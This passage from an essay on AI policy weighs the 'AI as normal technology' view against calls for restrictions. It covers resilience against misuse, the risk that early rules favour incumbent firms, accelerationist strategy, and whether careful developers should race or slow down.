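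The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more relaxed about the pace of change. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argued that new abilities take a long time to change the economy because companies first have to build products, reorganize their work and satisfy regulators. They said this delay gives workers and governments time to adapt. Employment figures from early 2026 fitted this view, though they can't show what effect later models will have.

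Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, acknowledge that this argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, since a criminal can already use AI to attack a hospital that may need years to adopt it safely. They recommend countering misuse with *resilience*, which means making society better at withstanding and recovering from attacks. For example, schools, hospitals and power grids could get AI tools to find their weaknesses, and companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders more carefully. These measures help whichever AI system an attacker uses, and even if the attacker doesn't use AI.

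The journalist Derek Thompson agreed with Kapoor and Narayanan about jobs but not about danger. He argued that AI develops abilities that surprise even its makers, which could justify extraordinary measures such as stopping companies from selling certain models. Kapoor and Narayanan object that such restrictions take effect before anyone has shown the harm, burden companies and honest users instead of criminals, and often bypass the normal lawmaking process.

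They also doubt that restrictions would work for long. Controlling nuclear weapons depends on enriched uranium being hard to make, but AI has no comparable bottleneck, and open models are only months behind the best closed ones. To hold back dangerous abilities, governments would have to control more and more research and publishing. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. This is a good warning about overreaction, but the comparison with AI is limited because encryption could never have helped anyone design a biological virus.

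Resilience is largely a future mitigation. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that it needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and that the US federal government is not known for doing these things well. Software maintained by volunteers has had few repairs, which shows how long this work can take even after someone has found the problem. Their case against restrictions is strongest if governments invest in resilience now. If governments neither restrict AI nor invest in resilience, people will face newer models with only the defences that exist today.

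### Rules that come too early or too late

Accelerationists often object that early rules protect companies that are already large. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen warned that the heads of big AI companies could profit from regulations that kept out start-ups and open-source competitors. Some evidence for this comes from the EU's privacy law. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that in the week after enforcement began in 2018, websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. The sites tended to drop smaller suppliers, so the market became 17 percent more concentrated. Most of the overall effect had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted among advertising suppliers.

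Governments can reduce this problem by exempting small developers, as long as small developers can't build the most dangerous systems. Early rules can also rely on the wrong measure. Anthropic found its thresholds ambiguous within three years, and now thinks that specifying safeguards for models several levels away is too rigid. A company can revise such a policy in weeks, but a legislature might take years to change a law.

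Waiting is risky even for accelerationists. In *Failing the Future*, a commentary from spring 2026, Leicht argues that by opposing nearly every rule, they are letting their opponents write the rules that will eventually come. After a serious accident, politicians will adopt whatever proposals are ready. Leicht wants accelerationists to support outside oversight of AI companies and help for workers, so that moderate politicians have something to defend.

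Some accelerationists are starting to call for stronger institutions. Leicht describes a policy plan from OpenAI that combines minimal restrictions on developers with much stronger public institutions, so that society can cope with rapid progress. On this view, if government is too weak to manage AI, we should strengthen government rather than stop AI. But Leicht notes that industry-backed political groups were still fighting modest state laws. It is inconsistent to ask the public to count on future institutions while funding efforts to prevent them.

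### Slowing down or putting careful developers first

When institutions are weak, people can try to slow AI until the institutions improve, or try to keep the most careful developers ahead. Anthropic's argument for dropping its promise to pause relies on the second approach. A careful company in the lead can give its newest model to defenders first, show that safeguards are affordable and influence what other companies do.

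An example with invented numbers shows when this could work. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 10 percent if a careful company leads and 20 percent if a careless one does. If the careful company takes part and has an even chance of leading, the average risk is 15 percent, compared with 20 percent if it stays out. But another strong competitor can also make everyone hurry, as in the model of racing firms. If the careful company's participation raises both risks by more than a third, the average rises above 20 percent, and joining makes a disaster more likely.

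Nobody has measured how much a company's participation speeds up its rivals. Every developer can also believe that it is the careful one, and the changes of February 2026 suggest that competition can weaken the commitments that made a company seem careful.

Slowing down has a similar weakness, since extra time helps only if someone uses it. Leicht estimates that AI abilities become widely available about nine months after the leading companies reach them. If hospitals need two years to strengthen their computer systems, a nine-month head start gives them little more than a third of the time they need, and it doesn't help if they put off the work. A pause also has to be enforced, and a government too weak to regulate AI may be too weak to do that.

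Weak institutions are a poor argument for delaying a product whose faults its maker can see and quickly repair, but a better one when the harm would be permanent and only a government can provide the missing safeguard. In cases between these two, a developer can release a model to defenders before the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and the government can require prompt reports of accidents while it works on broader laws.

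A company can also keep building while asking for a rule that slows everyone, including itself. Williams and Freund criticize Anthropic for not doing enough of this. If a careful company races only because nobody will agree to slow down, it ought to accept a slower pace once its rivals are willing to do the same.
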